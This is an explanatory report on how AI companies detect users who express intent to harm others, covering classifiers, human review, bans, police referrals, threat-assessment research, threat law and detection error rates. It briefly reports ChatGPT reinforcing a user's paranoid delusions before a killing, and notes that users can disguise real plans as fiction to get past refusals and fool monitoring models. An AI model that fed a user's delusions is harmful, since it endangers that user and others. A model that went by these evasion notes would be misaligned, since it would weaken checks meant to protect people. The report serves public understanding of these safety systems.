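# How AI companies handle users who express intent to harm others: detection, account bans and police referral

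## How an AI company comes to read a user's conversation

Internet companies use the term "trust and safety" for the work of keeping people from using a product to hurt others or themselves. Trust and safety staff write the rules, look for people who break them and decide how to respond. The field developed around social networks and online marketplaces, where other users could see most of the material that staff reviewed. Chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now apply it to conversations that users usually assume nobody else is reading.

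A company that runs a service like ChatGPT can read users' conversations because the model runs on the company's computers, and every message has to arrive there in readable form. The company then keeps the conversation, partly so that the user can return to it later. It also uses conversations to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) shows, from leaked internal documents, that human workers read ChatGPT users' prompts for this purpose, including sensitive personal details. Safety review is a separate activity, in which staff read a conversation because something in it suggested a broken rule or a danger to someone.

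The rules are in a usage policy, which every user accepts as a condition of access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, prohibits using the company's services for threats, intimidation or harassment, for terrorism or violence, for developing, buying or using weapons, for promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm, or for getting around the safeguards. Users who break these rules may lose access, and can appeal. Historians, novelists and people upset by the news can still discuss violence.

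A reviewer may find that a user has broken a rule but poses no danger, or the reverse. A teenager who asks for a bomb recipe on a dare has broken the rule on weapons but may be no threat to anyone. Another user may describe a plan to kill a neighbour without asking the chatbot for help. Messages like the second user's, which suggest that the user may seriously harm another person, are dangerous-intent content.

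OpenAI's monitoring predates ChatGPT. According to the change log attached to its policies, on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". It looked for a narrower range of activity than it does now. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

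### The path of a case

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the process, which starts with software because of ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI runs classifiers, which score how likely text is to belong to a category such as violent planning. It also uses reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. These tools flag conversations or accounts, meaning they mark them for further checking. A flag is not yet a decision, and OpenAI concedes that automated systems can pick up a signal but miss the intent behind it.

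(A flag is also distinct from a refusal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to turn down requests for help with violence, but a refusal is part of the chat and does not in itself put the exchange in front of a person.)

Trained staff then read the flagged passage together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says their access to user data is limited and subject to confidentiality rules. Reviewers may dismiss the flag, find that the user broke a rule, conclude that the user might carry out an act of violence, or pass the case on. It is harder to establish how long flagged conversations wait for review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages, and OpenAI's April post gives no target time for reviewing threats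 to others.

Escalation means passing a case to more specialised or senior staff. OpenAI escalates only a limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm. These staff investigate further and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Most enforcement then involves only the company and the user. The usual severe measure is an account ban, which withdraws access for breaking the rules. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced milder measures on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when the user seemed fixated on violence, and the company might pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's also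 get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

The last and rare step is a referral, which is a report that the company makes to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI makes one when it judges that a risk to other people is imminent and credible. It may therefore ban a user without telling the police, as it did in the case that prompted most of the current debate.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account but did not alert the authorities. McQue's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) focuses on that omission. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in an attack mainly at the town's secondary school. OpenAI now faces several lawsuits over its part in the events, as MobileSyrup noted in *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler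 Ridge shooter* (2026).

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) covers a case from Espírito Santo, a state in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer aged 36. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his son, who was eight, and attack the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he or the chatbot had introduced an idea.

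OpenAI cited this arrest as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, in the same October post in which it disclosed more than 200 referrals for July to September 2026. But the referral in this case came 54 days before 13 August, on about 20 June, before that quarter began. Rijo's larger complaint is that the figure has no baseline, because OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many led to an arrest, how earlier quarters compared or how many users the cases came from. Referrals are rare, at roughly one for every four million users in the quarter, based on the 800 million weekly users of a year earlier. No published figure yet shows whether the right cases were referred.

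### When the police ask first

Police also get much of their user data by sending the company a legal demand when they already have a suspect or a crime to investigate. The company decides whether the demand is valid and what it must hand over. OpenAI publishes counts of these requests every six months. The table combines OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with the newer totals on its *Trust & transparency* page.

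| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Of these, led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (for example, account details) | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content (the conversations themselves) | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

In an emergency request, the authorities ask a company for data without a warrant because they believe that someone's life or safety is in danger. If the company agrees, the result is an emergency disclosure. OpenAI agreed to one in ten of these requests in late 2025. Requests of all types rose from 309 to 794 between the two periods, which suggests that police forces are learning that chatbot records exist and are worth requesting.

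Police request records only when they already suspect someone. If only the chatbot company has noticed a user, the police won't ask for the records until something has happened, so only a referral from the company can warn them in time. These tables count the requests OpenAI receives and leave out referrals, which is why the October figure of 200 was news.

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house. According to OpenAI's child safety reporting, NCMEC reviews each report and sends it on to law enforcement. OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Several reports can concern the same user or image, but the total is still far higher than the few hundred violence referrals. Software can find known images by matching them against a list, which it can't do for threats in private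 chats, and the law doesn't impose the same duty to report those threats.

### The August 2025 disclosure

OpenAI drew wide attention to its handling of threats on 26 August 2025 with a passage in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about users in mental distress. OpenAI wrote that when it detected users who were planning to harm others, it routed their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might refer the case to law enforcement. It was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

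Much of the reaction was hostile, and Al-Sibai collected objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some readers feared what armed police would do when sent to a person in a mental health crisis. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would guard against swatting, in which a hoaxer makes threats while posing as someone else so that police raid that person's home. A public defender worried about lawyers, who often write about crimes for work. Al-Sibai also wrote that the reporting seemed to contradict recent remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called for ChatGPT conversations to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist or doctor. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, was less sympathetic to the critics, saying people had demanded guardrails for mentally ill users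 and were now getting them.

The distinction between self-harm and harm to others needs more defence than OpenAI gave it. Someone whose neighbour plans to kill them has not agreed to the risk and has no way of knowing about it. That is a better reason for the distinction than privacy alone, since a plan to kill a neighbour is just as private as a plan to kill oneself. The distinction also limits the number of police referrals. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, some 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. Referring even 1% of them would send police to 12,000 people a week.

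There are counterarguments. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* pointed out that a human therapist would have had to report a suicidal woman whom ChatGPT did not report. The two categories also overlap. The same article mentions a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions, and it is not obvious which category a reviewer would have put his conversations in before the killings.

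OpenAI has changed its rule for users under 18. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if such a user had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities where harm was imminent. OpenAI has announced no such change for adults, but it has added a way to alert someone other than the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer in advance. If the automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team then reviews the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers agree, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the chat.

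Trusted contacts and family alerts, the two alternatives to the police, have both had problems in practice. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, doubted that someone in crisis would manage to set up a trusted contact. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report on failures in the family alerts.

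### Services that the path does not reach

All of this assumes that the user has an account on the company's own chatbot. Many people use the same models through a product, such as a tutoring app or customer service chat, whose developer pays the model company for access. The model company may then be able to identify the developer but not the user, so it can cut off the developer's access but may have no name to give the police. OpenAI provides developers with moderation tools, and the developer is usually better placed to act on what those tools flag.

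Some business customers go further and obtain zero data retention, under which the model company does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Software can still check a message as it passes through, but human reviewers have no surrounding conversation to read and no earlier weeks of messages to compare it with. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it means the model company may have no record of a warning sign in the text.

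Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The messages then never reach the company that made the model, so it cannot read or flag them, and it has no account to ban. OpenAI has published safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable model for classifying content, and encourages developers to combine them with their own monitoring systems. A developer with a public product may well do so, but someone running a model alone at home has no reason to.

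## What counts as an expression of dangerous intent

Software and reviewers need a definition of dangerous-intent content before they can look for it. Here it means messages suggesting that the user may seriously harm another person. The word "suggesting" is deliberately weak, because someone has to read a message before anyone can know whether the user means it. The harm has to be serious, so a plan to egg a neighbour's car doesn't qualify. It also has to come from the user. A mother who writes that her son keeps talking about shooting up his school is reporting a danger, perhaps a grave one, but she is a witness, and a company that banned her account would lose its best source of information about him.

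A threat sent to a victim differs from one typed to a chatbot in who receives it. If a man texts his former wife that he will kill her, the text frightens her as soon as she reads it, even if he has no plan to act. The same sentence sent to a chatbot frightens nobody at that moment, but it matters as evidence of what he may do next.

Someone who asks for dangerous information is seeking the means to cause harm, but may not reveal a purpose. A refusal may be enough for a teenager acting on a dare, but it does little to stop a user who has already chosen a victim and has a weapon, such as a kitchen knife.

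In fiction and role play, the violence is attributed to a character. Schools and courts were arguing over the line between fiction and threats long before chatbots. *Court Distinguishes Between Threats, Free Speech* (Walsh, 2001) describes two rulings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court issued on the same day. The court protected a creative-writing essay in which an angry student beheads his teacher with a machete, but allowed punishment of another student who had said he planned to "do something similar" to the Columbine school shooting. Although the essay was far more graphic, the second student was talking about his own plans.

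Violent fantasies are harder to distinguish from intent because the user appears in them. People imagine hurting someone without having decided to do it, and some are horrified by the thought. Angry people also often use the language of killing for emphasis. Neither fantasies nor angry language amount to a stated intention, but reviewers can't ignore them because both can precede real violence.

The invented messages below sit near these borders.

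| Message | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a text to my ex saying I'll burn her house down if she talks to my lawyer." | Threat to a victim, in draft, and dangerous-intent content | The user wants to frighten a real person and may also mean the arson |
| "How much rat poison would it take to kill a grown man?" | Request for dangerous information | There is no target or stated purpose, and a crime writer could ask the same thing |
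| "In chapter nine Dale shoots his old boss in the car park. Make him colder about it." | Fiction | A character commits the violence, and the request is about style |
| "I keep picturing pushing my flatmate down the stairs. I'd never do it and it scares me." | Violent fantasy | The user rejects the act and finds the thought upsetting |
| "I will murder whoever designed this tax form." | Anger | This is a familiar exaggeration about nobody in particular |
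| "HR ended my career. On Friday they'll find out how that feels." | Dangerous-intent content | The user has a grievance, a target and a date, though the act is missing and could be a lawsuit |

One more message could change most of these classifications. The poison question would be more worrying if the user had spent the previous evening complaining about a stepfather who won't move out. So would Dale's murder if his boss had the same name and car as the user's own boss. The user's anger at HR would be much less worrying if they added that an employment tribunal sits on Friday. Users can also present a real plan as a story to get around a refusal, so a reviewer can't rely on the user's label for a message.

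### What threat assessors look for

Threat assessment is the professional practice of judging whether a person is moving towards violence, based on their behaviour and circumstances as well as their words. The US Secret Service developed much of it while protecting presidents and other public figures. Practitioners distinguish between making a threat and posing one, because many people who make threats never act and some attackers never threaten anyone.

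Assessors spend much of their work examining the person's plan, if there is one, including its target, means, timing and preparation. A specific target is more worrying than a general hatred of people, especially if the person has learnt the target's routine. Means are the things the attack would require, such as a gun, a car or a way into a building. Timing includes dates and deadlines, which often follow an event like a dismissal or a court hearing. Preparation is what the person has already done, such as buying ammunition, visiting the site or practising. It usually matters more than how the person words a threat, because it takes effort and leaves traces that someone can check.

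Assessors also want to know what is driving the person. A grievance is the person's belief that someone has wronged them and that the wrong calls for a response. Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause that crowds out work, friends and sleep. Leakage is when an attacker reveals their intent to a third party before an attack, such as by boasting to a friend or posting online. None of these signs is decisive alone. Most people with a grievance only complain, and buying a gun is ordinary in the United States.

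A chatbot company sees only part of this evidence. It may have months of messages that show a growing fixation in more detail than the user has shared with any friend. But it cannot know whether the user owns a gun, has a criminal record or has stopped going to work unless the user mentions it.

Police can sometimes compare a user's chats with his behaviour elsewhere. The Daily Wire, quoting The Palm Beach Post, reported on a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend. A deputy who read his messages to ChatGPT saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning, not "vague emotional outbursts". The man also allegedly texted her from disposable numbers, once sending only the name of her gym while she was inside it. This behaviour makes the deputy's reading much more convincing. But the logs held only the man's side of the conversation, the same gap the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained about.

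### What studies of attackers found about leakage

Interest in leakage comes largely from studies of people who carried out attacks. In 2002 the Secret Service and the US Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks committed by 41 attackers between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person, usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their target.

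The FBI's main study, a 2018 report by Silver, Simons and Craun, examined a broader group of 63 active shooters who attacked in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and whose case files were detailed enough to analyse. It found leakage in 56% of cases. The share was 51% among adults and 88% among shooters under 18, although only eight shooters were that young. About four in five shooters had a grievance. Where the researchers could establish how long the planning took, 77% of shooters had spent at least a week on it, so there was often time for someone to intervene.

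Leakage is therefore common among attackers, but the studies don't show how likely people who talk this way are to attack, because they began with attackers and had no comparison group of people who said similar things but did not attack. Suppose that 100 people carry out attacks over some period and 56 of them leak their plans. If 5,600 people in total said such things, one in 100 of them attacked, and if 560,000 did, the figure is one in 10,000. The FBI's 56% is compatible with either. The number of people who say violent things and never act is unknown, but people who have worked in a school or a call centre will suspect that it is large.

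Hindsight may also inflate the figures. Investigators who know that someone committed a massacre search that person's past remarks for signs, and friends remember comments they would otherwise have forgotten. Of the shooters in the FBI's study, 44% showed no known leakage, so a user who never expresses intent may still be dangerous.

It is also unclear whether telling a chatbot about violent intent means the same as telling a friend. Nearly all the leakage in these studies reached other people, who could be shocked, argue back or tell someone. Users may say more to a chatbot because they expect no consequences. Their messages may therefore be more candid than ordinary leakage, or they may contain far more idle talk. No published study has followed such users to find out which.

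### Whether words typed to a machine can be a threat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most violent talk from punishment, but it does not protect what courts call true threats. The Supreme Court set the current test in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016 Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages were banal, some implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him under a Colorado rule that required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

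The justices decided that this was not enough and vacated the ruling that had upheld his conviction. Prosecutors must show that the words, in context, seriously convey that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Jokes and exaggeration, such as the Court's example "I am going to kill you for showing up late", don't meet this test. Prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence. They don't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone or intended to attack.

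The majority chose recklessness as a compromise. Fear of prosecution can deter lawful speech, so a conviction has to depend partly on the speaker's state of mind, but a stricter test would make real threats harder to prosecute. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was too weak a safeguard for threats in general. In a separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, she worried that a high school student could go to prison for sending someone violent lyrics, and noted that outsiders are more likely to misread the language of religious and cultural minorities. The same worry applies to an AI company's reviewers, who are outsiders to almost every conversation they read.

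The law punishes threats largely for the fear and disruption they cause, so a user can be guilty of making a threat while posing no danger, or be days away from an attack without having threatened anyone in the legal sense. A company deciding whether to call the police needs to know whether the user is dangerous, and *Counterman* offers little help with that.

The legal test for threats is hard to apply to private messages to a chatbot. The Court has said that a threat depends on what the statement conveys "to the person on the other end", and a chatbot is not a person. Sotomayor pointed out that prosecutors can charge a threat even if it never reached its subject, but several lower courts have wanted proof that the speaker meant the words to reach somebody.

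The nearest precedents involve paper. In the Fifth Circuit's *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), the judges considered a drawing of a school under siege by armed attackers. Adam Porter had made it at home when he was 14, shown it to his mother, his brother and a friend, and put it away in a closet. Two years later his brother took the sketchpad to school by accident, and police jailed Porter for four nights. The judges held that a speaker loses constitutional protection only by intentionally or knowingly communicating a threat to its target or a third person, and that Porter had not done so. (He still lost his lawsuit, because the law had been too unclear to hold the school's principal liable.)

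Another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in 2002 about a letter a boy wrote at home about wanting to murder his former girlfriend. He had let a friend read the letter and had discussed it with the former girlfriend by phone. The law journal note *Doe v. Pulaski County* explains that the judges concluded he had intended to communicate it to her. In 2020 a Wisconsin appeals court reversed a finding against a boy over a drawing that he said he and a friend had meant to keep private. According to MTSU, a Tennessee university that hosts a First Amendment encyclopedia, the judges said courts should consider whether a threat went directly to its intended victim, how people reacted, and whether the speaker had said similar things before.

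When someone types to Claude or ChatGPT, the most obvious third person is a member of the company's staff. The user has accepted terms that allow staff to read flagged messages, but may not know this. A user who honestly believed that only software would process the words had no reader in mind, and so could hardly have disregarded a risk that readers would feel threatened. Prosecutors can reply that this belief becomes less plausible with every news story about a referral to police. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

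This problem does not arise when the chat is public. In 2025, federal authorities arrested a Florida man over threats to kill supposed clients of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had addressed some of the threats to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, but had posted them on X itself, according to Latin Times' *Florida Man's Unhinged Conversation With Grok Chatbot About Killing Epstein*.

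### The Florida "diary" case

The arrest of a 30-year-old Bonita Springs woman in Lee County, Florida, in September 2026 could bring the question of private chats before a court. According to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), she allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, at 5.10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" right then. At 1.07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that this was the "100% last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day.

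According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages and sent them to human reviewers because they were so severe, and the reviewers reported them to law enforcement. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) adds that a reviewer had judged the threat credible. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. This sequence comes from the investigators' account, and Anthropic has not confirmed it, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026).

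The messages contain several of the signs that threat assessors look for. They name a target and a time, and the second mentions a gun that she said she had just acquired. Without the gun, the first message could pass for an outburst. The delay is evidence against the threat, since she had written that she would act immediately but was still typing twenty hours later. Unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, police can check whether the gun existed. Based on these two messages, I expect most threat assessors would want someone to check, so the referral looks defensible even if the threat turns out to have been empty.

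The criminal charge is a felony count filed on 30 September under Florida Statute 836.10, according to court records cited in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The statute (Florida Senate, *2024 Florida Statutes*, 2024) covers anyone who sends, posts or transmits a written threat to kill or injure a person, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Companies that carry or store such messages are exempt.

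Under that wording, prosecutors don't have to show that the target saw the threat. *Written Threat to Kill or Do Bodily Injury*, a Tampa defence firm's guide, describes a 2013 ruling under Florida's earlier, narrower law. The ruling held that a Facebook post was "sent" only once the writer had displayed it where someone else could see it and the threatened person or a relative had viewed it. Legislators have since removed the requirement that the threatened person or a relative view the post. Prosecutors can now argue that typing a threat to Claude is enough, because Anthropic's staff may view what a user types.

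The statute also doesn't specify what state of mind the writer must have. In *N.D. v. The State of Florida* (2020), heard by Florida's Third District Court of Appeal, a 13-year-old had sent a police officer an Instagram message about blowing up the police department. Her lawyers argued that the law didn't distinguish between a real threat and venting. The judges upheld the law by interpreting it to require guilty knowledge, and said that courts must look at all the circumstances to tell true threats from crude hyperbole. Since *Counterman*, the Constitution has required at least recklessness. Unlike N.D., the woman in Lee County wrote to a chatbot rather than to a person.

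She later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to Sheriff Carmine Marceno. This has some force as a defence to the charge. If she expected no reader, her position resembles that of Porter, who kept his sketchpad in a closet, although Fifth Circuit rulings don't bind Florida's courts. The main weakness in the comparison is that Porter's drawing stayed in his house until his brother moved it, while her words went straight to a company whose privacy policy allows it to give data to the police to prevent serious harm. Marceno responded that users are "never truly anonymous", but her defence depends on whether she realised that a person might read what she wrote, rather than on anonymity.

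The explanation is much less useful as evidence that she was harmless. People do write real plans in diaries, and both Columbine attackers kept journals. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Student speech protections diminish in 5th Circuit* covers a student whose diary described plans for Columbine-like shootings at several schools. Police arrested him but no criminal charges followed, and the Fifth Circuit held that the school was entitled to act on the threat. Authorities can respond to a possible danger without treating the writing as a crime.

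The arrest also doesn't show that the woman was dangerous. The agency that arrested her was her alleged target, and it has used the statute freely. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) counted at least two dozen children arrested under it in Lee County since the start of 2020, including a boy who said he had texted a joke to a friend at the end of fifth grade. Little can be enough for an arrest elsewhere in Florida, too. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Aveda Institute Student Arrested for Written Threats to Commit a Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in January 2026 deputies arrested an 18-year-old who had captioned a photograph of herself with a line about shooting up her school. She told them she was frustrated over a dress code violation.

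Some of these charges are later dropped. LkldNow reported that prosecutors dropped a felony case against a Lakeland woman over an alleged veiled threat to her health insurer. They cited her apology and clean record, and said the insurer wanted no sanctions.

In the Lee County case, the court appointed a public defender and set the arraignment, where the defendant answers the charge, for 2 November 2026. As of early December, there seem to be no news reports of that hearing or any later step, so it is unclear how she has pleaded or whether her lawyers will argue that a message to Claude is not a message to another person.

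## Automated detection and the problem of rare events

Anthropic's reviewers read the Lee County messages because software had flagged them. Reviewers usually don't see what the software misses, and they lose time on what it flags by mistake.

The simplest tool on OpenAI's list is hash-matching, which looks for the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known illegal files. It makes very few mistakes, but it only works on files that someone has already catalogued. It could detect a known terrorist manual that a user uploads, but not a plan that someone types for the first time.

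A blocklist contains words, phrases, web addresses or other items that trigger a flag or a refusal wherever they appear. OpenAI hasn't said what is on its blocklists. A list of violent words would be a poor way to find dangerous-intent content, because words like "shoot" also have harmless uses, as in photography and basketball, and users can get around a listed word by misspelling it. Threats can also contain no violent words, like the earlier example of the employee who wrote that HR would find out on Friday how it feels. Blocklists work better for rare, specific strings, such as the address of a website that sells untraceable guns.

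Classifiers learn from many labelled examples, so they can recognise wording that isn't on a keyword list. The company chooses the score above which they flag a text. A lower cut-off catches more people who plan to harm others, but it also flags more harmless users, such as crime writers. Classifiers do worst when the same words could be harmless or dangerous depending on something outside the text, or when users write in ways that the training examples didn't cover.

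A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Given the company's rules and a whole conversation, it can assess whether the man a user describes shooting is a fictional character or the user's real boss. This takes more computing power than a simple classifier, so it makes sense to run the classifier on everything and the reasoning model only on what the classifier flags. Areias, Botelho and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026). A small classifier checks every message together with the earlier conversation, and a reasoning model is then meant to filter out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events. OpenAI hasn't published how its own tools fit together. A user who consistently lies about writing a novel may well fool a reasoning model.

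Anthropic distinguishes less sharply between classifiers and reasoning models. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), each classifier is a version of Claude that the company has instructed or specially trained to detect one type of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply with added instructions, stop the reply, or act against the account. It uses hashes only to compare uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

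Anthropic's investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity and monitor social media and hacker forums. These methods suit fraud and hacking, where offenders tend to work at scale and leave traces elsewhere. But a man who plans to kill his former wife may use Claude no more than anyone else. The post's examples of enforcement mostly involve spam, malware and influence operations. It doesn't mention referring threats to the police, although the Lee County arrest report describes such a referral a year after the post.

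### Patterns across conversations

A user might complain on Monday about a manager who humiliated him, ask on Wednesday when office receptions are usually unstaffed, and ask on Friday whether a shotgun fits in a sports bag. Each message alone would justify little concern, but together they contain a grievance, a possible target and possible preparation, which threat assessors look for. The wider record can also be reassuring. If the same user has spent forty conversations on a novel about a disgruntled clerk, the shotgun question is probably research for the novel.

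A classifier that scores each exchange separately will miss this kind of pattern, and adding up its flags doesn't help if no single message scored high enough to be flagged. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic tackled the problem when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Its example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks for money, and only the larger pattern shows which.

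In their system, a model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), recording what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and a model summarises the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its assessment. A human reviewer reads this report, opens the cited interactions and checks a random sample of the others.

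Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original text and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of dangerous users the system finds. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. That is encouraging, because nobody can list every way someone might prepare for violence. But the team built the system for computer use, and the worst real misuse it had found was advertising spam.

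In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced a related approach called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may bear on a serious risk. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. When a user who has talked about hurting someone later asks an ordinary-looking question, ChatGPT can take the earlier conversation into account.

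In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult harm-to-others cases, safe responses improved by 16% within one long conversation and by 52% across several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 91%. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether the right conversations reached a human reviewer, and OpenAI didn't link the summaries to human review in its announcement.

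Both methods require a company to compile notes on users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations. OpenAI's time limit also helps protect privacy, but presumably means ChatGPT will miss a grievance that builds slowly over a year.

### How often detection goes wrong

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its systems miss violent intent or flag it where there is none. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar complaint by the researcher Christakis that error rates in police referrals are largely undisclosed. The closest available evidence comes from research on mental health chatbots, which often includes a category for harm to others.

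These studies mostly report three figures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

The best results come from the easiest test, in which Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tried a filter made by their employer, Verily, on 1,800 messages written by language models (*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*). Half of the messages expressed some kind of crisis. The filter missed one of about 120 messages about violence towards others, and wrongly put eight other messages in that category. OpenAI's moderation model for developers flagged 91.6% of the messages about violence towards others, but only 42% of all crisis messages.

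However, the 900 harmless messages in this test were about topics such as appointments, insurance bills and lab results, so the filter didn't have to distinguish threats from violent fiction or jokes about murdering the boss. About nine in ten of the crisis messages also stated the danger outright. When the team tried the filter on messages written by people, this time about suicide and self-harm, its false positive rate rose from under 1% to 14%.

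Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, ran a harder test on 400 simulated conversations labelled by psychologists. Their two-stage system recognised 92% of the conversations that involved harm to others and wrongly put 7% of the rest in that category. Of the conversations it flagged for harm to others, 84% were correctly flagged. But the team had counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, that share fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm barely changed. More training can't entirely solve this problem, because the experts who would label the training data disagree about which conversations involve harm to others.

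The system also raised its first flag at least two messages later than the psychologists did in about a fifth of the risky conversations, which included self-harm. That delay could matter if a plan develops within an afternoon, though it may not matter much if the plan develops over months.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of which came from users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. A Gemini model flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read them all and confirmed only 82 (62%), even though the team had set a high cut-off to limit mistakes. Violent messages are probably far more common in this group than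 among chatbot users in general, so a much smaller share of the model's flags would be correct on ordinary traffic.

Role play is even harder to classify. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models on conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika, which many people use for friendship or romance. In one harmless exchange, the user's character screams as a man drags her away, and some models labelled this as physical aggression. In one set of results, only 48 of 465 safe conversations were labelled safe, a false positive rate of 90%.

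These error rates differ mostly because some sets of harmless conversations were harder to classify than others. Most people use ChatGPT for tasks like recipes, homework and code, which few classifiers would mistake for plans to kill someone. A company's false positive rate across all its users should therefore be much lower than the 7% that Areias and colleagues measured. But even a very low rate produces many mistakes on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

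### The arithmetic of rare events

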